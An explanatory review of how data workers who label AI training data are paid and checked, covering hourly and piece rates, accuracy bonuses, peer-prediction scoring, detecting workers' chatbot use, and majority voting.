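Many people who train AI systems now earn an hourly wage, but time limits and unpaid waiting can put them under much the same pressure as a piece rate. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15, conducted with TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns about $11.76 for each hour on the job.

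Some of these workers get an estimated completion time with each task, and more than half of this group felt it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. People with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

In 2026, the news site bianet reported the experience of a communications expert it called Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a recruitment platform. The client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and Victoria's paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three in her last two weeks.

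A cutoff like this can penalize careful work more than a piece rate does. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour and a careful answer takes 20 minutes. With a 30-minute limit, the worker earns $10 for that answer. If the client cuts the limit to 15 minutes, the same answer earns nothing, so the worker has to hurry, skip difficult tasks or work for free.

The platforms present this work as flexible, and bianet acknowledges that some people thrive on it. The article names neither Victoria's platform nor its client, so readers can't compare her account with theirs. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time, and that workers are suing Surge AI for alleged wage theft. Neither the settlement nor the lawsuit shows that the claims are true.

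Some platforms also make workers wait to find out whether they will be paid. A researcher who interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia wrote in The Conversation in August 2026 that US platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task, while Chinese platforms often pay only after the work passes an assessment. Workers can therefore spend hours on tasks and receive nothing. They often didn't know whether a person or an AI system was assessing their work, and they had little right to appeal.

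Payment on acceptance should encourage care, but only if careful work is more likely to be accepted. If an erratic assessor accepts 70% of both careful and rushed labels, a worker who spends 10 seconds on each label still earns four times as much per hour as one who spends 40.

These accounts document pressure on workers, but none measured errors in the labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* concludes that workers' lack of control over their work makes AI systems riskier. This is plausible, and the Planet Hunters experiment gives it some support, but testing it would require giving similar workers the same tasks with short and long time limits.

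### Choosing how to pay

Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ideas of fair pay. One is equal pay for equal output, which favours a piece rate. The other is payment for time worked, which matters most to people who live on these earnings. A buyer also has to consider how each scheme affects the labels.

A piece rate is a reasonable choice if the buyer can easily spot bad work. Mao and colleagues cite the Safelite Glass Corporation, which became 44% more productive after it switched its windscreen installers from hourly wages to piece rates. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged poor work. Without it, the installers might have fitted more windscreens but done it badly.

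Buyers often set a piece rate by timing a small batch and aiming for a particular hourly wage. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, the median worker wanted at least $12 an hour. At that wage, if workers in the timed batch take 40 seconds per label, the rate is about 13 cents a label. But if they were rushing and a careful label takes two minutes, careful workers will earn only $4 an hour. The buyer should time people who are known to be doing the task properly, which in this example would give a rate of 40 cents.

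Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, and the Planet Hunters results suggest that it is worth considering when mistakes have serious consequences. However, it can also pay people for idle time. Workers paid by the minute were inactive 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the others, even though the software ended a session after three idle minutes. Hourly pay also can't make up for a lack of knowledge. *Quizz* (2015) reports that paid workers who knew little about a quiz topic kept submitting poor answers under both hourly pay and a piece rate, while unpaid participants who did badly tended to leave.

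The evidence for quotas is promising but limited, and quotas may not suit labelling. A buyer who pays $2 for every 50 labels is still paying four cents a label, so workers can earn more per hour by rushing. They also risk losing the whole $2 if they stop at 49. A quota makes more sense when finishing the bundle is a sign of good work, as in a puzzle where workers must find every word.

Paying for training time removes a reason to skip the instructions. Suppose the instructions take five minutes to read and the job is 20 labels at four cents and 40 seconds each. Reading the instructions cuts the worker's earnings from $3.60 to about $2.62 an hour. For a job of 500 labels, the cut is only about five cents an hour, so paid training matters most when each worker does few labels. None of these experiments compared paid with unpaid training, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic and on workers'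 reports of poor preparation. A buyer who pays for training also has a reason to pay well afterwards, since low pay makes workers more likely to leave and their replacements will need training too.

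## Paying for accuracy when the right answer is known or unknown

Piece rates and hourly wages pay no more for an excellent label than for a barely acceptable one. Performance-based payment adds money, usually a bonus, for work of higher measured quality. It is easiest to use when the buyer already knows some of the answers.

### When a bonus improves the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. They randomly divided 1,000 workers into groups. Some got no bonus, some got an extra $1 whatever they did, and some got the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered either bonus found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered none. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, total pay averaged 97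 cents a worker with it, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional bonus.

The unconditional dollar's benefit is surprising because Mason and Watts had found that higher pay didn't improve quality. Ho and colleagues attribute the benefit to workers' beliefs about whether they would be paid. They promised about half of the workers the basic 50 cents for finding even one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others. Workers without the promise were apparently trying harder to avoid a rejection, and a larger payment gives them more to lose. In Mason and Watts's experiment, the instructions may already have shown workers what the buyer would accept.

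Ho and colleagues put these beliefs into a formula. A worker chooses the quality q that maximizes

p × P(accepted | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the basic pay, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of the effort, and both probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks that careful work would raise the chance of acceptance from 90% to 98% and the chance of a bonus from 20% to 70%, and the extra effort is worth 40 cents to them.

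| Offer | Expected gain from careful work | Worth the effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents, no bonus | 4 cents | No |
| 50 cents plus a 5-cent bonus | 6.5 cents | No |
| $1.50, no bonus | 12 cents | No |
| 50 cents plus a $1 bonus | 54 cents | Yes |

For someone who minds the effort less and values it at 10 cents, the flat $1.50 would be enough too.

In a second proofreading experiment, a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Shaw, Horton and Chen's *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) found little effect from most bonuses, but its bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30, according to Ho and colleagues. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on top of a basic payment of one cent. Even the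 smallest of these may have been enough to get workers' best effort, and the study had no group without a bonus for comparison.

The threshold for earning the bonus mattered less than its size, with one exception. Workers who had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found did about equally well, although the gain at 25% fell just short of statistical significance. Requiring 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who had to find "5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, even though 25% of 20 mistakes is also five. Workers given a number knew when they had done enough, while those given a percentage had to guess. A buyer who sets a low target as a fixed number may get little more than that.

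In another experiment, people looked at 20 pairs of pictures and decided whether each pair was identical. Those who could earn $1 for getting 80% right did better than those who received $1 regardless of accuracy, whether or not they knew about the payment in advance. But bonuses didn't help with every task.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did a bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | Yes |
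| Comparing pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear link | Not significantly |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear link | No |

Workers already transcribed 95% of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but listening harder doesn't help much if they can't understand the accent. Ho and colleagues recommend running a pilot at a fixed rate and offering bonuses only if slower workers do better. This is sensible, but conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, so the pilot can overstate how much a bonus would improve everyone else's work.

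### Double or nothing

Bonuses for correct answers also encourage guessing, because a wrong answer usually pays no less than a blank one. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a rule that gives workers a reason to skip questions they aren't sure about. The buyer chooses T, the confidence a worker should have before answering. The worker starts with a small bonus. On gold questions, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a wrong answer cuts it to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged.

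For a worker who is right with probability p, the expected multipliers are

answering: p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

skipping: 1

Answering therefore raises the expected bonus only if p is greater than T. Workers don't know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to every question. In one of Shah and Zhou's tasks, workers judged whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge. The bonus started at 5.9 cents and grew by half for each of three gold questions they got right, up to about 20 cents, so T was two-thirds. A worker who was 60% sure of an answer did better to skip the question.

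A buyer could also get workers to skip when they should by adding up one point for each correct answer, T points for each skip and none for each mistake. But this pays much more to people who do no work. The table compares average bonuses for three gold yes-or-no questions when T is one-half and the maximum is 80 cents.

| Worker | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
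| Skips everything | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Flips a coin for each answer | 40 cents | 10 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that makes workers skip at T and also pays no bonus to someone whose every attempted gold answer is wrong. The key step is short. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

T × (bonus if right) + (1 − T) × (bonus if wrong) = (bonus if skipped).

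Suppose the worker has got one gold question wrong. If they skip the rest, every answer they attempted is wrong and the bonus is zero, so the right-hand side is zero. Since a bonus can't be negative, both terms on the left must also be zero. The bonus therefore stays at zero even if the worker gets the next question right, and repeating the step extends this result to any number of questions.

Good workers can easily lose their bonus under this rule. In a flag-identification task with eight gold questions, the bonus started at 0.2 cents and doubled with each correct answer, up to 51 cents. Someone who is right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Answering still pays far more on average than skipping, but a cautious person might skip questions they probably know. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do many small tasks, so their earnings average out. They also give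 a version for people who dislike risk, but the buyer has to know how workers value money.

They tested the rule on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, which included naming dog breeds and reading number plates, with 35 workers for each task and payment scheme. Workers paid under the rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who got a fixed bonus per correct gold answer, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. Because skipping leaves the buyer with fewer labels, they also compared majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the new rule reduced errors in the votes, often by half or more.

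However, the workers on the fixed bonus had no skip button, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the button and how much from the pay. Shah and Zhou doubt that people fully understand a pay scheme they see for only a few minutes, and they didn't expect moderate changes in the amounts to matter much. This suggests that much of the gain came from the button. A buyer could test this by giving one group the button without the special bonus.

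A third group could also say how sure they were. On the bridge task, "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 1.5 for a correct answer and by zero for a wrong one, while "moderately sure" multiplied it by 1.4 or 0.5. To maximize expected earnings, a worker should skip below about 56% confidence, choose "moderately sure" up to about 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that. Workers were more often correct when they said they were surer.

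### Paying people for agreeing

A buyer who has no known answers can compare workers with one another. Paying for plain agreement encourages everyone to give the most common answer without looking at the task, so peer prediction schemes try to pay only for agreement that comes from looking at the same thing. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes the underlying idea as rewarding answers that help predict what other people will say.

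Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, offer a simple rule for yes-or-no questions. Suppose Ana and Ben both label photograph 1, Ana also labels photograph 2, and Ben also labels photograph 3. Ana's score for photograph 1 is

(1 if they agree on photograph 1, otherwise 0) − (1 if her label for 2 matches his for 3, otherwise 0).

The second term estimates how often two workers would agree regardless of what the photograph shows. If half the right answers are "yes" and each worker is independently right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of shared photographs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their answers to different photographs match 50% of the time, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say "yes", their answers match every time on both shared and different photographs, and they score zero.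 If both flip coins, their average score is also zero.

The buyer multiplies the score by a sum of money large enough to cover the effort. If a worker values the effort of a careful label at two cents, the multiplier must be at least 11 cents. It must be higher when one answer is rare. If 90% of the right answers are "yes", the same careful workers give matching answers to about 62% of pairs of unrelated photographs, their average score falls to 0.065, and the multiplier must be at least 31 cents. Single scores can be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one to each. Luck affects scores a lot in short jobs. When both answers are equally common, a careful worker's average over 25 photographs would typically differ from the expected 0.18 by about 0.14.

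Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that under their payment scheme, each worker does best to work carefully and report honestly if everyone else does, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays better. Under some earlier schemes, workers could earn more by all saying "good". But the proof assumes that workers can't collude and that each either examines the item or guesses independently, so it doesn't cover cases where several workers can see the same clue with little effort.

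Suppose Ana and Ben secretly agree to say "yes" whenever the file number is even. They then agree on every shared photograph and on half of the unrelated ones, which gives them an average score of 0.50, almost three times what they would earn by working. They can also get 0.50 without talking, while making identical mistakes, if both prefer the longer of two chatbot replies or both copy their answers from the same AI tool. An honest worker paired with either of them may score close to zero. Keeping partners anonymous and choosing them at random makes a secret agreement harder, but it doesn't help when most workers share a bias or a tool. A few gold questions could help because they compare workers' answers with known correct answers instead of with each other's.

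In another approach, the Bayesian truth serum, workers give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If 30% of workers call a page offensive but the average prediction was 20%, "offensive" earns a bonus. Workers can therefore gain from an honest minority view, but honesty is guaranteed to pay best only when many people answer each question, which is expensive for labelling.

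Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 incentive schemes, one of them a truth serum, on Mechanical Turk workers. Most schemes, including appeals to social motives, had little effect on accuracy, but the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers improved it. Workers probably couldn't calculate what a truth serum would pay them, so the improvement may have come from having to think about other people's answers. The result is encouraging for buyers, but it is weak evidence that the mathematics of such schemes works as intended. It also complicates the explanation that the bonuses were too small, since small sums seem to have mattered when workers could lose them for disagreeing.

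### Bonuses for matters of preference

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that each question has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. Preference comparisons may not have one, and a careful worker with unusual tastes can look careless. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using pairs with a nearly undisputed winner as gold questions. The candidates are the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, and experts can then check them. In most of the six datasets examined in the paper, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

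They tested 90 Prolific workers using comparisons with known answers and, hidden among the comparisons, instructions such as "Please select the first option". The comparisons were better at separating accurate workers from inaccurate ones, perhaps because the instructions stand out even to someone who is skimming. The experiment didn't compare workers who could earn a bonus with workers who couldn't, so it supports using these comparisons to test workers but doesn't show whether the bonus improves accuracy.

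Adding gold questions improves the incentive only slowly if workers earn a fixed bonus for passing a test. A longer test measures effort more precisely, so workers can safely reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues calculate that with n gold questions, the buyer's shortfall from the ideal of observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the bonus rises steadily with the score instead. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would then cut the shortfall by about 75%, compared with 58% for the fixed bonus. These are long-run rates that assume workers respond precisely to their incentives, so they are a reason to try a sliding bonus but don't predict how well it will work.

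The second paper also proposes basing the bonus on self-consistency, which doesn't require a right answer. If a worker with stable preferences pays attention to 90% of questions and picks at random on the rest, repeated answers match about 90% of the time. At 50% attention, they match about 62% of the time. The buyer has to swap the two replies before repeating a question, to catch anyone who always clicks on the same side. Even then, a worker can pass by always choosing the longer reply, and a bonus for consistency encourages such rules.

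*Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with ordinary chatbot users, whom nobody has screened or hired. Its method shows them replies from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's replies. If careful people prefer that model 70% of the time, they will choose it in about 35 of 50 comparisons, while someone clicking at random will choose it in about 25. The method doesn't need a known right answer for any single comparison, but it gives less weight to people who honestly prefer the weaker model's style.

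Some labelers may care more about the resulting model than about the bonus. Suppose four people rate a political answer 40 out of 100, and a fifth would honestly give it 60. The average is 44. The fifth person can raise it to 52, closer to their real view, by claiming 100. Using the median removes this incentive because it stays at 40 either way, but it ignores how strongly people feel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in RLHF research, where protecting training from manipulation can reduce the quality of the final model.

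### Paying for what the learner achieves

The buyer ultimately wants a system that works, so one option is to pay teachers according to how well the system learns. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that this is impractical for a language model, because its training mixes data from many sources and the buyer can tell little about any one worker from the result. A small system with a single teacher avoids this problem.

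In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) had 100 Mechanical Turk workers each train an image recognizer on their phone. The instructions were to make one that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". Each worker chose three similar objects at home, such as spice jars, took 30 photographs of each, tested the recognizer, and then trained it again from scratch. Workers earned $5, plus $2 if their photographs passed a "robustness test" and $3 if their second attempt did better than the first.

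Varied photographs help a recognizer work in new conditions. In the first round, 77 people varied their photographs in some way, but only 11 varied all four of size, viewpoint, background and lighting. The remaining 23 people took 30 near-identical pictures of each object, and some of them thought this consistency was good. Most people didn't change their approach in the second round, despite the larger bonus. The only significant change was that fewer people varied the background.

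Many participants had no reason to think anything was wrong, because they tested their recognizers on their own photographs, and 30 didn't vary those either. When Hong and colleagues asked what they would do differently, 22 said they would change nothing or didn't know what to change. Their recognizers scored an average of 0.98 out of 1 on their own test photographs. Paying by that score would have rewarded people for making the test as easy as possible.

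The researchers never ran the robustness test because everyone had chosen different objects, which left no common set of photographs to test the recognizers on. They checked only the quality of the pictures and paid everyone the full $10. The study also had no group on flat pay, so it can't show whether the promised bonuses made people try harder. It does show that many people didn't know how to earn them. A buyer who wants to pay for results would need to test each recognizer on photographs the teacher hasn't seen, then show the teacher which ones the recognizer got wrong.

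## Dealing with workers who use AI to answer

Payment per task also rewards workers for passing the question to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words. They expected this to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who got the summary from ChatGPT in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

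Using a chatbot can be as fast as clicking carelessly, and its answers usually look good enough to pass, whereas the buyer may reject careless ones. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with the records of their submissions. Buyers had paid for 99.6% of the submissions made with AI help and 99.7% of the others. They had paid for all 60 submissions in which a worker used ChatGPT despite a clear ban. Workers also use AI for reasons other than money. In a survey described by Stanford University's business school, the most common reason Prolific users gave was that they needed help expressing their thoughts.

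AI answers can be better than workers' own and still be the wrong thing to collect. The 2023 team and three colleagues repeated the summarizing task on Prolific for *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). The summaries that looked AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' keywords, compared with 31% for the rest, but were also much more alike. They might suit someone who just needs summaries, but they are no use for the kind of study the task came from, which examined how people lose information when they retell something.

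If workers copy a chatbot's choices in preference comparisons, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences instead of people's, and hiring more workers does not fix this.

### How common it is

Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so they were likely to find a lot of AI use. They trained a classifier on 128 summaries that people had written for the earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. In tests, it classified 99% of summaries correctly.

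They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It classified 21 of them (46%) as AI-written when the cutoff was a probability of 50%, and 15 (33%) when the cutoff was 98%. The range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff, and the statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20% to 61%. With the stricter cutoff, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which is reassuring, though five is a small sample.

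Estimates of AI use were 33–35% among 161 workers on Prolific. In a second Prolific experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% among those who faced no restrictions.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more typical survey, with multiple-choice and open-ended questions about drones and privacy. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025, all with approval rates above 98%. They flagged participants whose pattern of copying and pasting suggested they had used a chatbot, or who admitted using one.

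| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk, with copy and paste blocked | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The last figure comes from a separate reading of the answers and other records, because participants could not paste normally. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. But 41% of the participants in the five-minute Mechanical Turk survey had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The platform has since closed, and its 84% is a poor guide to rates elsewhere.

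Suspected AI users wrote longer answers (a median of 31 words, against 12 for the others), and their answers were more alike. Only 67% of them passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others. Language models can easily pass such checks, so Xu and Malkin think these people used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to the platforms.

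All these figures come from writing tasks or surveys that include writing. Sehgal and colleagues studied a much wider range of work, covering 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT at least once, they used it on only 1% of all submissions. This is compatible with the higher estimates, because workers are less tempted to use ChatGPT for most Prolific studies than for writing a medical summary.

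The true rate could be higher than 1%, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which isn't true of all Prolific workers.

Fully automated answering also seems rare on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a 13th. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool.

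### Ratings and comparisons

There is less evidence about AI use in the answers that reward models usually learn from. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved a subjective or personal response, such as a preference. So workers use AI for more than writing. But these percentages cover only assisted submissions, so they don't show how often workers who are asked for a rating get it from a chatbot. Someone who compares long replies all day may be more tempted to use one than someone filling in a short survey.

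Checks on writing style don't work when the answer is a click, and Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts workers' agreement on unrelated questions from their agreement on shared ones, can reward people who copy the same chatbot. To address this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer also put the questions to a language model, then apply the rule separately to each group of questions on which the model gave the same answer.

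Suppose half the right answers are "yes" and the model is right 70% of the time. On the photographs the model labels "yes", two workers who copy it agree every time, but their labels also match on every unrelated pair, so they score zero. Two careful workers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of shared photographs and match on 53% of unrelated pairs, so they score 0.15. If the model is right 95% of the time, the careful workers' score falls to about 0.03, which makes them hard to tell from the copiers, although most of the copied labels are then right too.

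Zhang and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies made by Prolific workers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. A real worker outscored a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% without the extra step and 65% for plain agreement. Some real workers still scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to look more closely at someone's work but doesn't prove they cheated.

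### Requests, barriers and checks

Asking workers not to use AI can help. In the second Prolific experiment, the researchers randomly assigned workers to different combinations of requests and barriers. Directly asking them not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy the text, cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to use their own words, without mentioning AI, made no significant difference.

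The direct request also made the summaries slightly worse, lowering the share of keywords they kept by 5.8%. The result was similar among the summaries that seemed to be human-written. The researchers suspect workers became wary of reusing phrases from the abstract. If so, a buyer could avoid the problem by telling workers they may quote the source.

Xu and Malkin asked people to agree to work without AI. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance, but the request takes almost no effort to add. It also deterred some AI agents, which can fill in a web survey by themselves. Xu and Malkin tested three agents in February 2026. When the survey included the request, Claude refused to complete it in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity completed it in seven of 30. Gemini refused every version of the survey.

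Blocking copy and paste had a worse side effect. 29% of Mechanical Turk workers who faced this barrier gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. The barrier made it harder to paste a chatbot's answer but gave workers no reason to think about the question. It also removed the paste records, which had been the best evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin therefore advise against blocking, though they think it might work better on other platforms.

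They recommend recording how people type and paste, and telling participants about it. Prolific warns that typing signals are unreliable on their own because they wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use in their own crowdsourced data, 28 had taken unusually fast work as a sign of it. Workers who admitted using AI for the Prolific summaries finished 22% sooner. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

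An unexpected open-ended question can also help detect AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the 153 others. However, some people would sincerely choose a scientist, and chatbots' typical answers may change with the next model.

When AI use is rare, even a good check can flag mostly honest workers. Suppose a check catches 90% of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are AI-assisted, it flags 305, 270 of them correctly. If only ten are AI-assisted, it flags about 59, nine of them correctly. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, withholding pay for flagged submissions would mostly punish honest workers. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, and a buyer can do the same while leaving suspect answers out of the data.

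Looking at a worker's record across many jobs is more useful. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 21 of the 408 workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them would lower the rate of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A platform can spot these workers more easily than a single buyer can, which is one reason to choose the platform carefully. In Xu and Malkin's experiments, the platform also made more difference than the request did.

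### AI help that the buyer allows

Some buyers give workers AI suggestions to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this practice in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 people recruited through Prolific. The main task was to label 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19, with 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

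| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's accuracy, judged by the majority's labels (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotations labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows compare no suggestions with plain text suggestions. People with suggestions were no faster, perhaps partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding. People still followed the suggestions when told they came from AI.

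The study can't show whether the new labels were worse. The quotations were hard to label, and a suggestion may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked. But someone using the new labels to study why people got vaccinated would reach a different conclusion about how many relied on data. The rise in GPT-4's accuracy is misleading, because the people judging GPT-4 had already seen its answers. Seeing the same suggestions can also inflate agreement between workers.

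AI help looks better in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where Liu, Zeng and colleagues used people and language models to clean up preference data for training reward models. They had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons with increasing amounts of help. They then added each set to the starting data and trained a reward model on the combined data.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
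|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the type of task and what makes a good reply | 72.1 |
| Also detailed rules, a search engine and AI tools | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before the checking already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided checking may only reflect differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain with the full set of tools is much harder to explain by those differences. In a separate comparison, having language models check the data without people or human-labelled examples added only 0.1 points.

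The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code to see whether it worked. The rules let them consult other AI systems but not rely on them completely, and the annotators made the final decision. The experiment combined all these aids, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI. Several of the benchmarks also test whether a reward model can recognize correct answers, which is where fact-checking should help most, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

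AI help is most likely to improve a label when it gives the worker evidence they can check. For example, a worker comparing two programs does better to run both than to guess which one works. But if a worker asks a chatbot which of two poems is better, its answer replaces the opinion the buyer is paying for with one the buyer could get directly, probably for less money.

Buyers who want workers' own judgments as well as the benefit of suggestions could record each worker's answer first, then show the suggestion and let the worker revise it. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test this order, but it would reveal how often the suggestion changes people's minds. The first answers would also provide a fairer test of the model that made the suggestions.

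## Combining several workers' labels

Even with fair pay and sensible checks, some labels will be wrong. The simplest remedy is a majority vote among several workers. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculate how often the vote is right when 2N + 1 workers answer a yes-or-no question and each is independently right with probability p:

q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) · p^(2N + 1 − i) · (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N.

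Here i is the number of workers who are wrong, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. For three workers who are each right 70% of the time, q = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Votes per item | Workers right 60% of the time | Right 70% | Right 80% | Right 70%, but all wrong on the same tenth of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 90% | 79% |
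| 5 | 68% | 84% | 94% | 83% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 99% | 88% |
| 25 | 85% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The last column assumes that a misleading interface or a shared habit leads everyone to the same wrong answer on a tenth of the items. On the rest, workers are independently right 78% of the time, which keeps their overall accuracy at 70%. These shared errors make almost no difference with up to five votes. After that the gains taper off, and no number of votes can lift accuracy above 90%. The items everyone gets wrong will also look like the buyer's best data, because all the workers agree on them.

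A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single worker. If three workers make independent errors and are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the buyer would do slightly better to use only the best worker.

### Another label or a new item

The same money can buy either a second label for an old item or a label for a new one. To compare these options, Sheng and colleagues took 12 existing datasets, hid the true labels and generated noisy ones by flipping each true label with a fixed probability. They then trained decision trees on the results.

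In a mushroom dataset with 100 items and labels that were right 60% of the time, extra labels for the same items improved the classifier more than new items did. With 50 items and labels that were right 80% of the time, new items helped more. Relabelling therefore makes sense when labels are poor and the learner has already seen enough items that another would add little. Otherwise, it is better to label new items.

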